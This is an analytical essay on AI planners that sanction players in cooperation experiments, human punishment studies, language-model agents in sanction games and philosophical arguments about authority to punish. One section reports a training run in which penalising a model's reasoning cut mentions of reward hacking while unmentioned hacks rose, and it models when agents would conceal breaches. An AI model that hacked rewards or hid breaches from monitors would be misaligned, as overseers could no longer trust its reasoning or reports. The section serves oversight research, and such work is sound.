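Groups of four played a public goods game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. The coins that players put in a shared fund grew by 60 percent, and a "referee" divided the proceeds. Each group played ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then voted for the one they wanted in a final paid block. Each referee's chance of being selected equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

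The planner faced three rules that correspond to familiar positions in political philosophy:

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Planner's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 61% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | According to the fraction of their coins that each player put in | 55% (951 of 1,744) |

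The planner's policy was closest to the liberal egalitarian rule, since it took account of how much a player could afford to give. This similarity is probably why that rule was the hardest to beat. When three players had only 2 coins each, the planner got 47 percent of the vote against that rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.

The main departure was that players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. If everyone has 10 coins, three players put in all of theirs and the fourth puts in 3, the fund grows to 52.8 coins. An equal split would give each player 13.2, leaving the fourth with 20.2. Under the planner's policy, the fourth player would finish with little more than the 7 coins they had held back, while someone who put in nothing would still have 10. Below the threshold, a player who starts to cooperate by giving a little can therefore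 end up worse off than one who gives nothing.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the results screen showed what everyone would have received from an equal split next to what they received after the referee's intervention, so a low contributor could see exactly how much the referee had taken away. Players could escape this sanction more easily than exclusion from the common pool, because they got new coins every round and the planner had no memory of what they had done before.

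The researchers also tested the planner against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 new participants who played under both, 62 percent voted for the planner, the harsher of the two. The human referees were less willing to give the richest player a very low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of what they had.

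These votes show less than the word "democratic" suggests. The simulated players used to train the planner voted according to how much they had received relative to their starting coins, so the planner's objective was a forecast of votes based on payouts. The real players didn't know whether a referee was a person or a machine, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have preferred the human referees if they had known. A majority can also vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions protect some rights from being overturned by a vote.

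They also deny that their results support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies, and elected representatives would then decide whether to carry them out. On that view, winning a vote in an experiment would justify proposing a rule but would not give anyone the authority to impose it.

### A planner that kept defectors connected

Two planners with different objectives both learned to withhold money from free riders. This is weak evidence that punishment is what works, because both planners could influence players only by deciding how much each one received. They could hardly have learned a gentler way to discourage free riding than paying less.

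In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), sixteen people played in a network, and in each of 15 rounds they chose whether to help all their neighbours at a cost to themselves. The planner could recommend that two players form or break a link, and the players could refuse. It could not change how much money anyone had.

Earlier researchers had tackled this kind of game by separating defectors from cooperators, a form of ostracism. The planner instead learned to move defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. By the last round, 77.7 percent of choices under the planner were cooperative, compared with 61.2 percent under a hand-written rule that kept defectors apart and 42.8 percent when the network never changed. Defectors under the planner never earned less on average than cooperators,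 so fear of losing money can't explain why people cooperated.

The planner became stricter over time. It sent defectors more invitations to connect with cooperators in the first rounds than in the last, and it increasingly recommended breaking links between the two as the game went on. The researchers turned this pattern into a simple rule based on the players' last choices and the round number. The rule recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector about 5 percent of the time at the start and 72 percent of the time by the end. With 224 new participants, the rule supported cooperation about as well as the planner had.

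Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner that could pay to reward or penalize two artificial players in a repeated game. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation had spread and rewards had become expensive, it switched to penalizing defection, which cost little because defection was now rare. A planner may therefore punish because punishing is cheap. Anyone deciding whether a learned sanction is necessary should first ask what else the planner could have done and who would have had to pay for it.

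### From the laboratory to other settings

The common-pool experiments had nearly 5,000 participants, and the results held up across several rounds of testing. The simulated players also predicted how people would behave under the readable rule, although they had not been trained on that rule. This is good evidence about this game and these players, but there are several reasons to be careful about generalizing from it.

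The players had very little money at stake. Each unit was worth 0.8 pence, so a player in a fully cooperative group would keep about 11 pence a round and lose about 34 pence by missing three rounds. Someone who loses a few pence for reasons they don't understand may calmly carry on, and the simulated players learned to imitate that reaction. A courier who loses three days of work may be unable to pay the rent, and so may react less calmly.

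The participants were volunteers from a crowdsourcing website who spent about 15 to 35 minutes on the study. The researchers collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the planner cut off some kinds of people more than others. If people outside the United Kingdom and the United States respond to exclusion with anger, a planner trained on these volunteers will not have learned to account for that, and the exponent of 22 could be wrong for them too.

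The researchers also discarded the roughly 10 percent of games in which a player dropped out. Most of these players may have lost their connection or got bored. But if some left because the manager had stopped offering them anything, the remaining games make exclusion look more tolerable than it was.

Players also had no way to contest an exclusion, talk to the others or take their units to a different pool. This was partly deliberate, since Koster and colleagues wanted to know whether a manager could sustain cooperation among people who cannot organize themselves. But it limits the comparison, because in most real settings people can at least complain. The planner beat simple formulas in groups that couldn't talk, which doesn't show whether it would beat the rules that a fishing village or a group of couriers might agree on among themselves.

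*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the method to large networks of overlapping pools, but tests it only on simulated players that follow a fixed mathematical rule for changing strategy. The simulation can model players who run out of resources, but not players who resent a sanction or deny the planner's right to impose it.

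## When punishment helps a group and when it harms it

In the experiments by Koster and colleagues, only the planner could sanction anyone. Most experiments on cooperation instead let players punish one another at their own expense, and these are the best evidence on whether sanctions leave a group better off. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, which set the pattern, players saw how much the others had given after each round of the public goods game and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. The punisher bears the whole cost while the group shares any benefit, so players who care only about money should leave punishment to others. Many punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Groups with this option could reach almost full cooperation.

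### What a punishment costs

In a common version of the game, the target loses three coins for every coin the punisher spends. In the four-player example from the background section, three players give 20 coins each and a free rider gives none. The three can cancel the free rider's gain of 12 coins by spending 4 coins between them. All 16 coins disappear from the game, so the group's total drops from 116 to 100.

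If the free rider then starts giving 20, the group earns 12 coins more per round than before and recovers the cost by the end of the second round. If the free rider never changes, the group loses 16 coins every time it punishes. Punishing could still be worthwhile if the others would otherwise stop giving too, which would reduce the total to 80. But the group benefits most from punishment when the threat is enough and players rarely have to carry it out.

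### Cities where students punished contributors

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran this game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player could spend up to ten coins to punish each of the others, and nobody learned who had punished them.

In every city, some students punished people who had given at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities students punished these people as harshly as they punished people who had given less than they had. The table lists ten of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

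| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 coins) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Students in Athens contributed more than students in Melbourne when punishment was not allowed, but less than half as much when it was. So how much people contribute without sanctions is a poor predictor of how much they will contribute with them. Across all 16 cities, average contributions were much lower where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions, whereas earlier experiments of this kind in the United States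 and Western Europe had always found an increase.

Herrmann and colleagues compared these results with two national indicators. One used surveys to measure how far residents thought tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging were justified. The other rated the rule of law, including the quality of police and courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. Students also punished free riders more where people condemned cheating more strongly.

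These correlations cover 15 countries, with one or two groups of students from each, so they can't establish that weak courts lead people to punish contributors. Other national differences fit the pattern about as well. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China is an exception because the students in Chengdu rarely punished contributors.

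### Why anyone would punish a contributor

Of the explanations for antisocial punishment, revenge has the most direct evidence. Herrmann and colleagues found that students who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was strong in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the rest. The students didn't know who had punished them, so they could only guess, and high contributors were the most likely suspects. Some students must therefore have taken revenge on people who had punished nobody.

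Another possible motive is competition. A player who spends one coin to take three from someone else gains two coins relative to that person, whatever either of them contributed. Raihani and Bshary argue that much punishment serves this purpose, and cite a one-round public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators. With no later rounds, those free riders can't have been trying to make others contribute more. This fits the competitive explanation, although anger would also explain it.

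Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that low contributors may resent generous players for making them look bad, but they did not test this. Some of the punishment they count as antisocial may be well meant. A player who gave 5 coins and punishes someone who gave 6 could be trying to get everyone to give more. In most of the cities, students punished contributors less the more those contributors had given, as we would expect if some of the students were trying to raise contributions.

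The evidence that punishment reforms free riders is also weaker than it looks. In all but one of the cities, students who gave less than their group's average and were then fined gave more in the next round, though the increase was statistically significant in only 11. Raihani and Bshary point out that conditional cooperation could produce the same pattern, since a low contributor in a generous group may give more even without a fine. They cite two-player experiments in which punishment had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for this. In some studies, people who were punished cooperated less afterwards.

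A planner has an advantage over human punishers because it doesn't punish out of grudges or to defend its rank. But its sanctions can still look like spite to the people it punishes. For example, the common-pool planner cut off players who had just sent back a sizable amount.

### Punishing the wrong person

In all these games, players saw exactly what everyone had given. Raihani and Bshary note that outside the laboratory, a punisher often doesn't know who cheated. The worked example can show how quickly mistakes cancel the benefits of a sanction.

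Suppose a monitor misclassifies givers and free riders at the same rate, and everyone it flags as a free rider pays a fine. Free riding still gains a player 12 coins before any fine. If the monitor is wrong 10 percent of the time, it fines free riders 90 percent of the time and givers 10 percent of the time, so the fine has to be 12/0.8, or 15 coins, to make giving as profitable as free riding. Even if all four players give everything, the monitor still sometimes fines them. Full cooperation is worth 48 coins a round to the group, but these mistaken fines reduce that gain if the coins leave the game.

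| How often the monitor is wrong | Fine needed | Average fines per round when everyone gives | What remains of the 48-coin gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| 10% | 15 | 6 | 42 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 25% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 33.3% | 36 | 48 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 96 | −48 |

The losses grow faster than the error rate because a less accurate monitor makes more mistakes and also requires a larger fine. An institution that returned the fines to the group would avoid the loss in the group's total. But if its monitor were wrong a third of the time, it would still take 36 coins at random from people who had done what it asked.

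The sanction also becomes less just as it reduces free riding, because a larger share of the players it punishes are innocent. If a monitor is wrong 10 percent of the time and one player in ten free rides, half of the players it flags are innocent. If everyone complies, every player it flags is innocent. A low rate of free riding is therefore not evidence that the remaining sanctions fall on the right people.

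### The effect across 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments tested a few versions of the game, and small changes to the rules can make a large difference. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once, including the number of players and rounds, the price and strength of punishment, and whether players could chat. They ran each setting with and without punishment, keeping everything else the same.

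The researchers measured welfare as normalized efficiency, which puts each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody gave anything and 1 is what it would earn if everyone gave everything and nobody spent coins on sanctions or rewards. The first wave of games covered many settings once each. The second wave, which they registered in advance, covered 20 new pairs of settings with 8 to 12 repetitions.

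| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins given, without and with punishment | 73% and 80% | 74% and 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, without and with punishment | 0.71 and 0.63 | 0.72 and 0.68 |
| Largest loss of efficiency from punishment | 44% | 44% |
| Largest gain | 43% | 29% |

On average, then, people gave more but ended up poorer. A group that gives 80 percent of its coins and loses nothing to punishment would have an efficiency of about 0.8. The groups in the first wave reached 0.63, so punishing seems to have used up about 17 points of efficiency to gain 7. This is a rough estimate, because some groups could also reward one another and the averages don't weight every game equally.

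The average loss is less certain than the increase in giving. In the second wave it was about half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The range of outcomes was wide in both waves, and it matters more than the average for anyone designing an institution. The 29 percent gain is probably a better guide to the best case than the first wave's 43 percent, because the first-wave extremes come from grouping similar settings that the researchers had run only once.

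Alsobay and colleagues then trained statistical models on the first wave to predict how well groups with punishment would do in the second. To find out which features mattered, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the best model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | How it affected groups with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Did better |
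| Coins start in the shared pool | 18% | Did better if players could give any amount, worse if they had to give all or nothing |
| More rounds | 11.5% | Did better, but only if players could chat |
| Players can also reward one another | 4.6% | Did better |

Longer games helped less when players could see what others earned. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may lose the will to enforce the rules when they see free riders prospering, or may find it easier to retaliate. They also suggest that chat lets a group agree on what it expects and avoid punishing the same person several times. The experiment did not test these explanations.

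The number of coins a target lost for each coin spent on punishing made almost no difference to the predictions. Severity may still matter for a planner, because that number ranged only from one to four in these games, and no single player could exclude another for the rest of the game, as the proportional rule did in the common pool.

The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the second-wave results. Both groups' average forecasts were hardly better than guessing the overall average for every setting, and none of the 553 people did better than the best model, which explained about half of the variation. The size of the model's lead is uncertain because there were only 20 new settings. Still, the forecasts suggest that intuition, even an expert's, is an unreliable guide to whether a sanction will help a particular group.

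A planner's sanctions probably would not cause the same average loss. When one player punishes another, both lose coins and nobody receives them. When the common-pool planner withholds an offer, the units stay in the pool or go to someone else. Withholding can therefore hurt the person sanctioned without making the group poorer, so the group's total is a poor measure of how much harm the sanctions did.

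### Leaving punishment to an institution

The experiments in the 16 cities and the theory of competitive punishment both suggest that players should not control sanctions themselves. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as another reason modern states discourage revenge and punish centrally. Raihani and Bshary expect punishment to work better when institutions prevent punishers from using it to gain an advantage over others.

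People sometimes choose to join a group with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) in which participants chose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 92.9 percent had chosen the group with them, and free riding there had almost disappeared. Members did the punishing themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a central authority.

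*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested that choice more directly with 238 students in Vienna. In each of 50 rounds, the students chose either to sit out or to play a cooperation game with no punishment, with punishment by other players, or with a punishment fund. A player who contributed 1 unit to the joint project gave the others 3 units to share and got nothing back from their own contribution.

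With punishment by players, contributors saw how many people had given nothing and could pay half a unit for each free rider to reduce that person's earnings by 1 unit. With the fund, players paid half a unit before anyone knew whether there would be free riders. Each free rider then lost 1 unit for every player who had paid. Because players paid into the fund even when there was no one to punish, each earned only 1.5 units a round if everyone cooperated, compared with 2 units under punishment by players.

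A punishment fund has its own free-rider problem, because a player can contribute to the project and leave others to pay for enforcement. The researchers therefore tested two versions of the fund, each in nine groups. The first fined only people who had given nothing to the project, and no group adopted it. The second also fined people who had not paid into the fund, and six groups came to rely on it. Contributions to the project were also far more common under the second version.

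A fund that fines people who don't pay for it is more stable because non-payers can be identified. When nobody is free riding, a player who would punish looks like one who wouldn't, but anyone can see who has paid into a fund. The researchers calculated that once at least three players are all paying into such a fund, none can gain by stopping.

The experiment did not test whether central punishment prevents abuse. Under its rules, only contributors could punish, and they could punish only free riders, so antisocial punishment was impossible. The fund also never fined the wrong person.

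Replacing many punishers with a single planner also changes how errors add up. When four players misjudge someone, their errors may differ and partly cancel out, but a planner repeats the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, in every group it manages.

### When the players are AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose a group and decided how many of 20 tokens to give. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The agents could see one another's past choices but could not talk, and their identifiers changed every round, so they couldn't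 build reputations.

| Players | Average given (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
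| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The o1 and o3-mini models were early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As a group they cooperated less than the others, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing on the grounds that this maximized its own payoff. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents. The researchers could also afford only one run of o1-preview. The variation between models is more likely to last than the ranking. A sanctioning rule that suits one model may fail with its replacement, so operators should retest the rule whenever they change the model.

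All the models rewarded more often than they punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understood deterrence at all. A simpler explanation may be that a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens.

Those punishments reduced earnings. Llama's copies gave 5 tokens a round more than GPT-4o's but earned slightly less, 46.8 against 48.1. With the same contributions and no punishments, they would have earned about 51.2. The difference of 4.4 tokens corresponds to roughly one punishment per agent per round. Earnings varied a lot between Llama's five runs, but the pattern resembles the one Alsobay and colleagues found in people, where contributions rose and earnings fell.

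### Penalties that teach concealment

Penalising an AI agent also risks changing what it reports more than what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google's researchers studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. They analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

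Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

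In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the pressure probably caused the drop. This is still evidence from one small run. The model also need not have planned to hide anything, because training that penalizes a kind of sentence makes such sentences rarer whether or not the model's conduct changes.

Agents that plan ahead could conceal breaches for a different reason. Suppose an institution fines every breach it learns of 24 coins, and it discovers a quarter of the breaches that agents don't report. An agent then pays 24 coins if it reports a breach, but only 6 on average if it hides it. Reducing the fine for reported breaches to 5 coins would make reporting a breach cheaper than hiding it, but an agent that gains 12 coins from each breach could then break the rule, report it and still keep 7 coins.

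One solution is to fine agents 14 coins for a breach they report and 60 for one they conceal. Concealing a breach would cost 15 coins on average, so reporting it would be slightly cheaper, and neither option would leave the agent with a profit. But a fine of 60 does more damage whenever the monitor is wrong. Better monitoring would allow a smaller fine. It would also help to base sanctions on evidence the agent can't edit, such as the state of a shared database, and to reserve its written reasoning for diagnosis.

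### What to put in the objective

If a planner is trained to maximize contributions, the average result of Alsobay and colleagues would count as a success. The objective should measure what everyone has left after sanctions, including the people sanctioned and anyone who pays for enforcement. The common-pool planner's objective partly did this, but because it counted only the total, completely excluding one player could score no worse than a small loss for each of the four. Designers who think exclusion is worse have to build that into the objective or forbid exclusion.

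They also need a separate term for wrongful sanctions. If a planner is scored only on total earnings and the fines go back to the group, its score doesn't fall however many wrongful sanctions it imposes, because the total stays the same. Training in simulation makes such a term possible, because the simulator records what each player really did and can hide or distort some of that information before it reaches the planner.

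The simulated players are a harder problem because they imitate particular people, and people's responses to sanctions differed widely across the 16 cities. In cities with more antisocial punishment, fining low contributors did much less to raise their contributions (a rank correlation of −0.87). A planner trained on simulated students from Boston might learn to let players punish one another, and then be used with groups in Athens, where contributions were no higher with punishment than without it.

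To correct this, the designers would need recordings of people from the place where they plan to use the rule, playing under sanctions like the ones the planner can impose. More data from Boston would not help, and neither would data from Athens if it came only from games without punishment. If people there will be able to retaliate, for example by leaving bad ratings for one another, the recorded games have to allow that too. Otherwise the simulated players will never retaliate, because the people they imitate had no way to do so.

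## Who has the authority to punish: the arguments for and against

A sanction can make everyone in a group better off even if nobody had the right to impose it. Suppose a man photographs badly parked cars on his street and sends their owners fines at the council's rates. He makes no mistakes and the parking improves, but the drivers owe him nothing because he lacks authority, the right to impose the sanction. He can't gain that right by being accurate or getting good results.

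The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) points out that legal punishment presupposes a state with the political authority to make laws and punish those who break them. A trained planner has no authority of its own. The dispute is over whether people with authority can use it to adopt a rule a planner designed, or to let the planner apply one.

### Punishment as blame

The philosopher Antony Duff sees punishment as a form of communication. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the Right to Punish*, explain that on his view the state conveys moral disapproval to offenders and invites them to repent, which it can do only if it has the standing to call them to account. His theory suggests an argument against punishment by AI:

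1. To punish people is to blame them for a wrong and call on them to answer for it.
2. Only a member of their moral or political community has the standing to do that.
3. An AI system is not a member of any such community.
4. An AI system therefore cannot punish anyone.

Many philosophers doubt that punishment is essentially blame. A court can express blame by convicting someone, so it isn't obvious why it must add a fine or a prison sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duff answers that the hardship is a kind of secular penance, which focuses offenders' attention on what they did and lets them make amends. Critics reply that amends are worth little unless they are voluntary. *Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell, 2025) defends the wider idea, arguing that punishment is justified by expressing a fitting message.

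Anyone who thinks punishment exists to deter can reject the argument at this point, but must then answer Hegel's complaint that threats treat a man "like a dog" instead of giving him moral reasons. A learned rule that nobody can read is open to a worse complaint, because it doesn't even tell people what to avoid, as a threat does. The players whom the common-pool planner cut off had to guess what would have prevented it.

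The claim about standing is also open to dispute. Duff bases standing on a prior relationship, which in domestic criminal law is shared citizenship. Long argues in *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents* that the wider moral community should play a greater role. Current AI systems don't seem to be citizens or members of that community.

Human authorities can lose standing too. Vogt, in *Standing to Punish*, quotes Duff's example of an offender whom the community has excluded from an adequate share of its goods, and who might fairly say that the court has no standing to call him to answer. Lacey and Pickard (2020) argue against the reasoning behind such claims, which is that a state shares responsibility for crimes when it leaves people in conditions known to lead to crime. The poverty trap in the common pool is an unusually clear case, because the manager keeps sanctioning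 a player for a failure that the sanction causes. A human manager who did this would have no more standing to blame the player than a machine has.

Someone could accept the whole argument and still let an AI system design the rule. A judge who imposes a fixed fine for shoplifting condemns the thief, even if someone else chose the amount and the judge thinks it too high. Similarly, if a council adopted a sanction that a trained system had found, and its officials told offenders what they did wrong, the blame would come from the council. It is much harder to say who is blaming whom when software stops offering jobs to a courier and nobody at the company knows.

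The company might say that it has only imposed a penalty, like a parking ticket, and isn't blaming the courier. That avoids the problem of standing, but the courier still loses the wages, and the company still needs another justification for taking them.

### Acting in the public's name

In the debate over private prisons, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel raised a different objection. They argue in *The Case Against Privatization* that private bodies cannot execute some of the state's decisions. A private body can do what the state ordered, but its actions don't count as the state's and so don't express the state's condemnation. For example, if a court sentences a man to a month's confinement, and before the police arrive a neighbour locks him in a cellar for exactly a month, he has lost the same amount of time but hasn't served the court's sentence.

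A prison company acts under a contract with the state, so it is closer to a public official than the neighbour is. But Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, say that privatization still cuts the link between decisions and citizens, and so wears away their sense of shared responsibility. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, extend the argument to algorithms that public institutions use. Applied to sanctions, it has these steps:

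1. Some decisions, including decisions to punish, are legitimate only if someone makes them in the public's name.
2. A decision is in the public's name only if it meets three conditions: transparency, "particitability" (roughly, openness to participation) and challengeability.
3. Decisions by AI algorithms often fail these conditions, for structural reasons that better technology won't remove.
4. Such decisions are therefore not the public's, however good they are.

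*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) likewise warns that the problems it identifies would probably persist even if engineers overcame bias and opacity.

*Consequences Matter More*, a response to Harel on private prisons, grants for the sake of argument that only state employees can punish. It replies that a society could still choose a private substitute, "schpunishment", if it had better results. This is a fair point against anyone who tries to settle the matter by definition. But schpunishment can't express public condemnation, so only its results can justify it. Volokh (2024) reviews Dorfman and Harel's book on the subject and considers the book one of the two most sophisticated attempts at an objection to privatization that doesn't depend on results. He also thinks many supposedly fundamental objections are either not fundamental or not really about privatization.

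That last suspicion seems right about AI design. The one-line rule that Koster and colleagues wrote for the common pool can meet all three conditions. Citizens could read it, argue that the exponent of 22 is too harsh, and vote for a lower one. They couldn't have that argument about the planner's network. The structural failure is therefore a problem with unreadable policies, not with every rule that comes out of training.

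Using a machine does not always break the link with the public. A speed camera has no discretion, because the legislature has already decided what counts as speeding and what the penalty is. But a planner that works out who loses what in each round makes decisions that the public never made. This objection therefore grows stronger as a rule leaves more to the machine.

It also has little bearing on private institutions. Sports clubs suspend members and delivery platforms suspend couriers without claiming to act for the public. Any authority they have to do so must come from another source, most likely agreement.

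### When nobody can answer for a mistake

Matthias's influential 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers responsibility to the operator by setting out how the machine will behave, but a machine that keeps learning has no such manual.

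If a learning machine imposes a wrongful sanction, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a decision only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise.
2. Nobody has that control over the individual decisions of a learning machine.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. Nobody can therefore answer for the wrongful sanction.
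5. Nobody should impose sanctions that no one can answer for.

Matthias does not draw the final conclusion. He thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

The claim that nobody has control is too strong for many learned rules. Matthias's lift goes on learning while people ride in it, but an organisation can stop training a planner before anyone uses it, as Koster and colleagues did, and then test the policy as often as it likes. If it finds that the policy wrongly sanctions 3 people in 100 and uses it anyway, it can't plead ignorance of these errors just because it didn't know whom they would affect. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Whoever strikes a similar balance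 between missed free riders and wrongful sanctions has made a choice that others can ask them to defend.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes two things that may be missing when a robot harms someone. Victims may find nobody who has to compensate them, or nobody who deserves punishment. Lawmakers can solve the compensation problem with insurance funds or strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. Danaher thinks the other gap is harder to close, and argues for it in six steps:

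1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. People will therefore look to blame robots, or those who make and program them.
4. Neither will be suitable targets. The robots lack the necessary moral capacities, and the people will usually not have acted with intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
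5. If people want someone to blame and no one is suitable, there is a retribution gap.
6. More use of robots will therefore create such a gap.

The first step rests partly on experiments in which people punished violations of group norms even when doing so left them worse off, and in proportion to how blameworthy they thought the offender was. Danaher describes a mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment allow, rather than objecting to robots.

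A courier who wrongly loses a week's work could therefore get the wages back and still find nobody who deserves blame. Having nobody to blame is a real loss, but it probably doesn't deprive an institution of the authority to punish. Courts sometimes convict innocent people even though the police, jury and judge all acted carefully. Nobody may be to blame then either, but a higher court can quash the conviction and the state can pay compensation. Authority seems to require someone who has to explain the mistake and has the power to undo it, whether or not that person is to blame. A company can appoint such a person for a learned rule. The job will be much harder if software also applies the rule, because then nobody may notice the mistake until the courier complains.

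### A rule that nobody can state

Appointing someone to answer for mistakes doesn't help if that person can't tell what counts as one. This leads to an objection that is more specific to learned policies:

1. To authorise a rule is to decide that it should apply.
2. Nobody can decide this without knowing what the rule requires and what happens to those who break it.
3. Nobody can state what an unreadable learned policy requires.
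4. Nobody has therefore authorised it.

An organisation that runs such a policy has at most authorised the use of a machine. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, in which engineers can read and correct each rule.

Observing an AI planner can partly show when it punishes. Koster and colleagues reported that their planner usually cut players off for one to five rounds, but they had no rule that explained why it also cut off some players who had just sent back a sizable amount. An organisation that knew only this much could claim to have authorised short exclusions of free riders, but could hardly claim to have authorised the exclusion of these other players.

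The argument's weak point is its claim that people must know what they authorise. Legislators vote for long bills they haven't read in full. They require drivers to take "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out what that means. They also let agencies set fines that legislators will never see. If all this is legitimate, a council could surely delegate some decisions to a planner.

But people who delegate in these ways can still find out what the rule is. Someone has read each clause of the bill, a court gives reasons when it decides what care is reasonable, and an agency publishes its fines. Delegation also has limits, and a court can strike down a fine that exceeds the agency's powers. A council could limit a planner too. For instance, it could bar the planner from excluding anyone for more than three rounds and from ever excluding anyone who sent back at least 71 percent, the share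 that keeps a full pool going. The council would then know the worst the planner could do and how residents could avoid it, and it would have authorised only sanctions within those limits.

### Rules from unlikely authors

Supporters of learned rules can begin with an ordinary fact about lawmaking, which is that the people who enact a rule are often not the people who wrote it:

1. Whether a rule is justified depends on what it requires, what effects it has and who put it in force.
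2. None of these depends on who first thought of it.
3. It is therefore no objection to a rule that an AI system designed it.

Legislators adopt drafts from civil servants, law commissions and lobby groups, and they copy laws from other countries. Whether a law is justified does not seem to depend on who proposed it, since a bad person can propose a good speed limit.

A rule's origin is still evidence about its likely faults. A sensible legislator reads a tobacco company's draft of a smoking law with particular care. Rules produced by a training run need a different kind of care, because training selects whatever raises the objective, even if it causes harm that the objective leaves out. The faults are therefore likely to be in places where the designers didn't think to look.

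Human drafters can also explain what a clause was for, which helps when a case comes up that they didn't foresee. Suppose a player in the common-pool game sends nothing back because their internet connection failed. A drafter could say that the rule was aimed at people who choose to keep everything. The only reason anyone can give for the exponent of 22 is that it produced the highest earnings in simulation. A council considering such a rule has to supply other reasons itself, and if it can't think of any, it should hesitate to adopt the rule, even if the simulation results were good.

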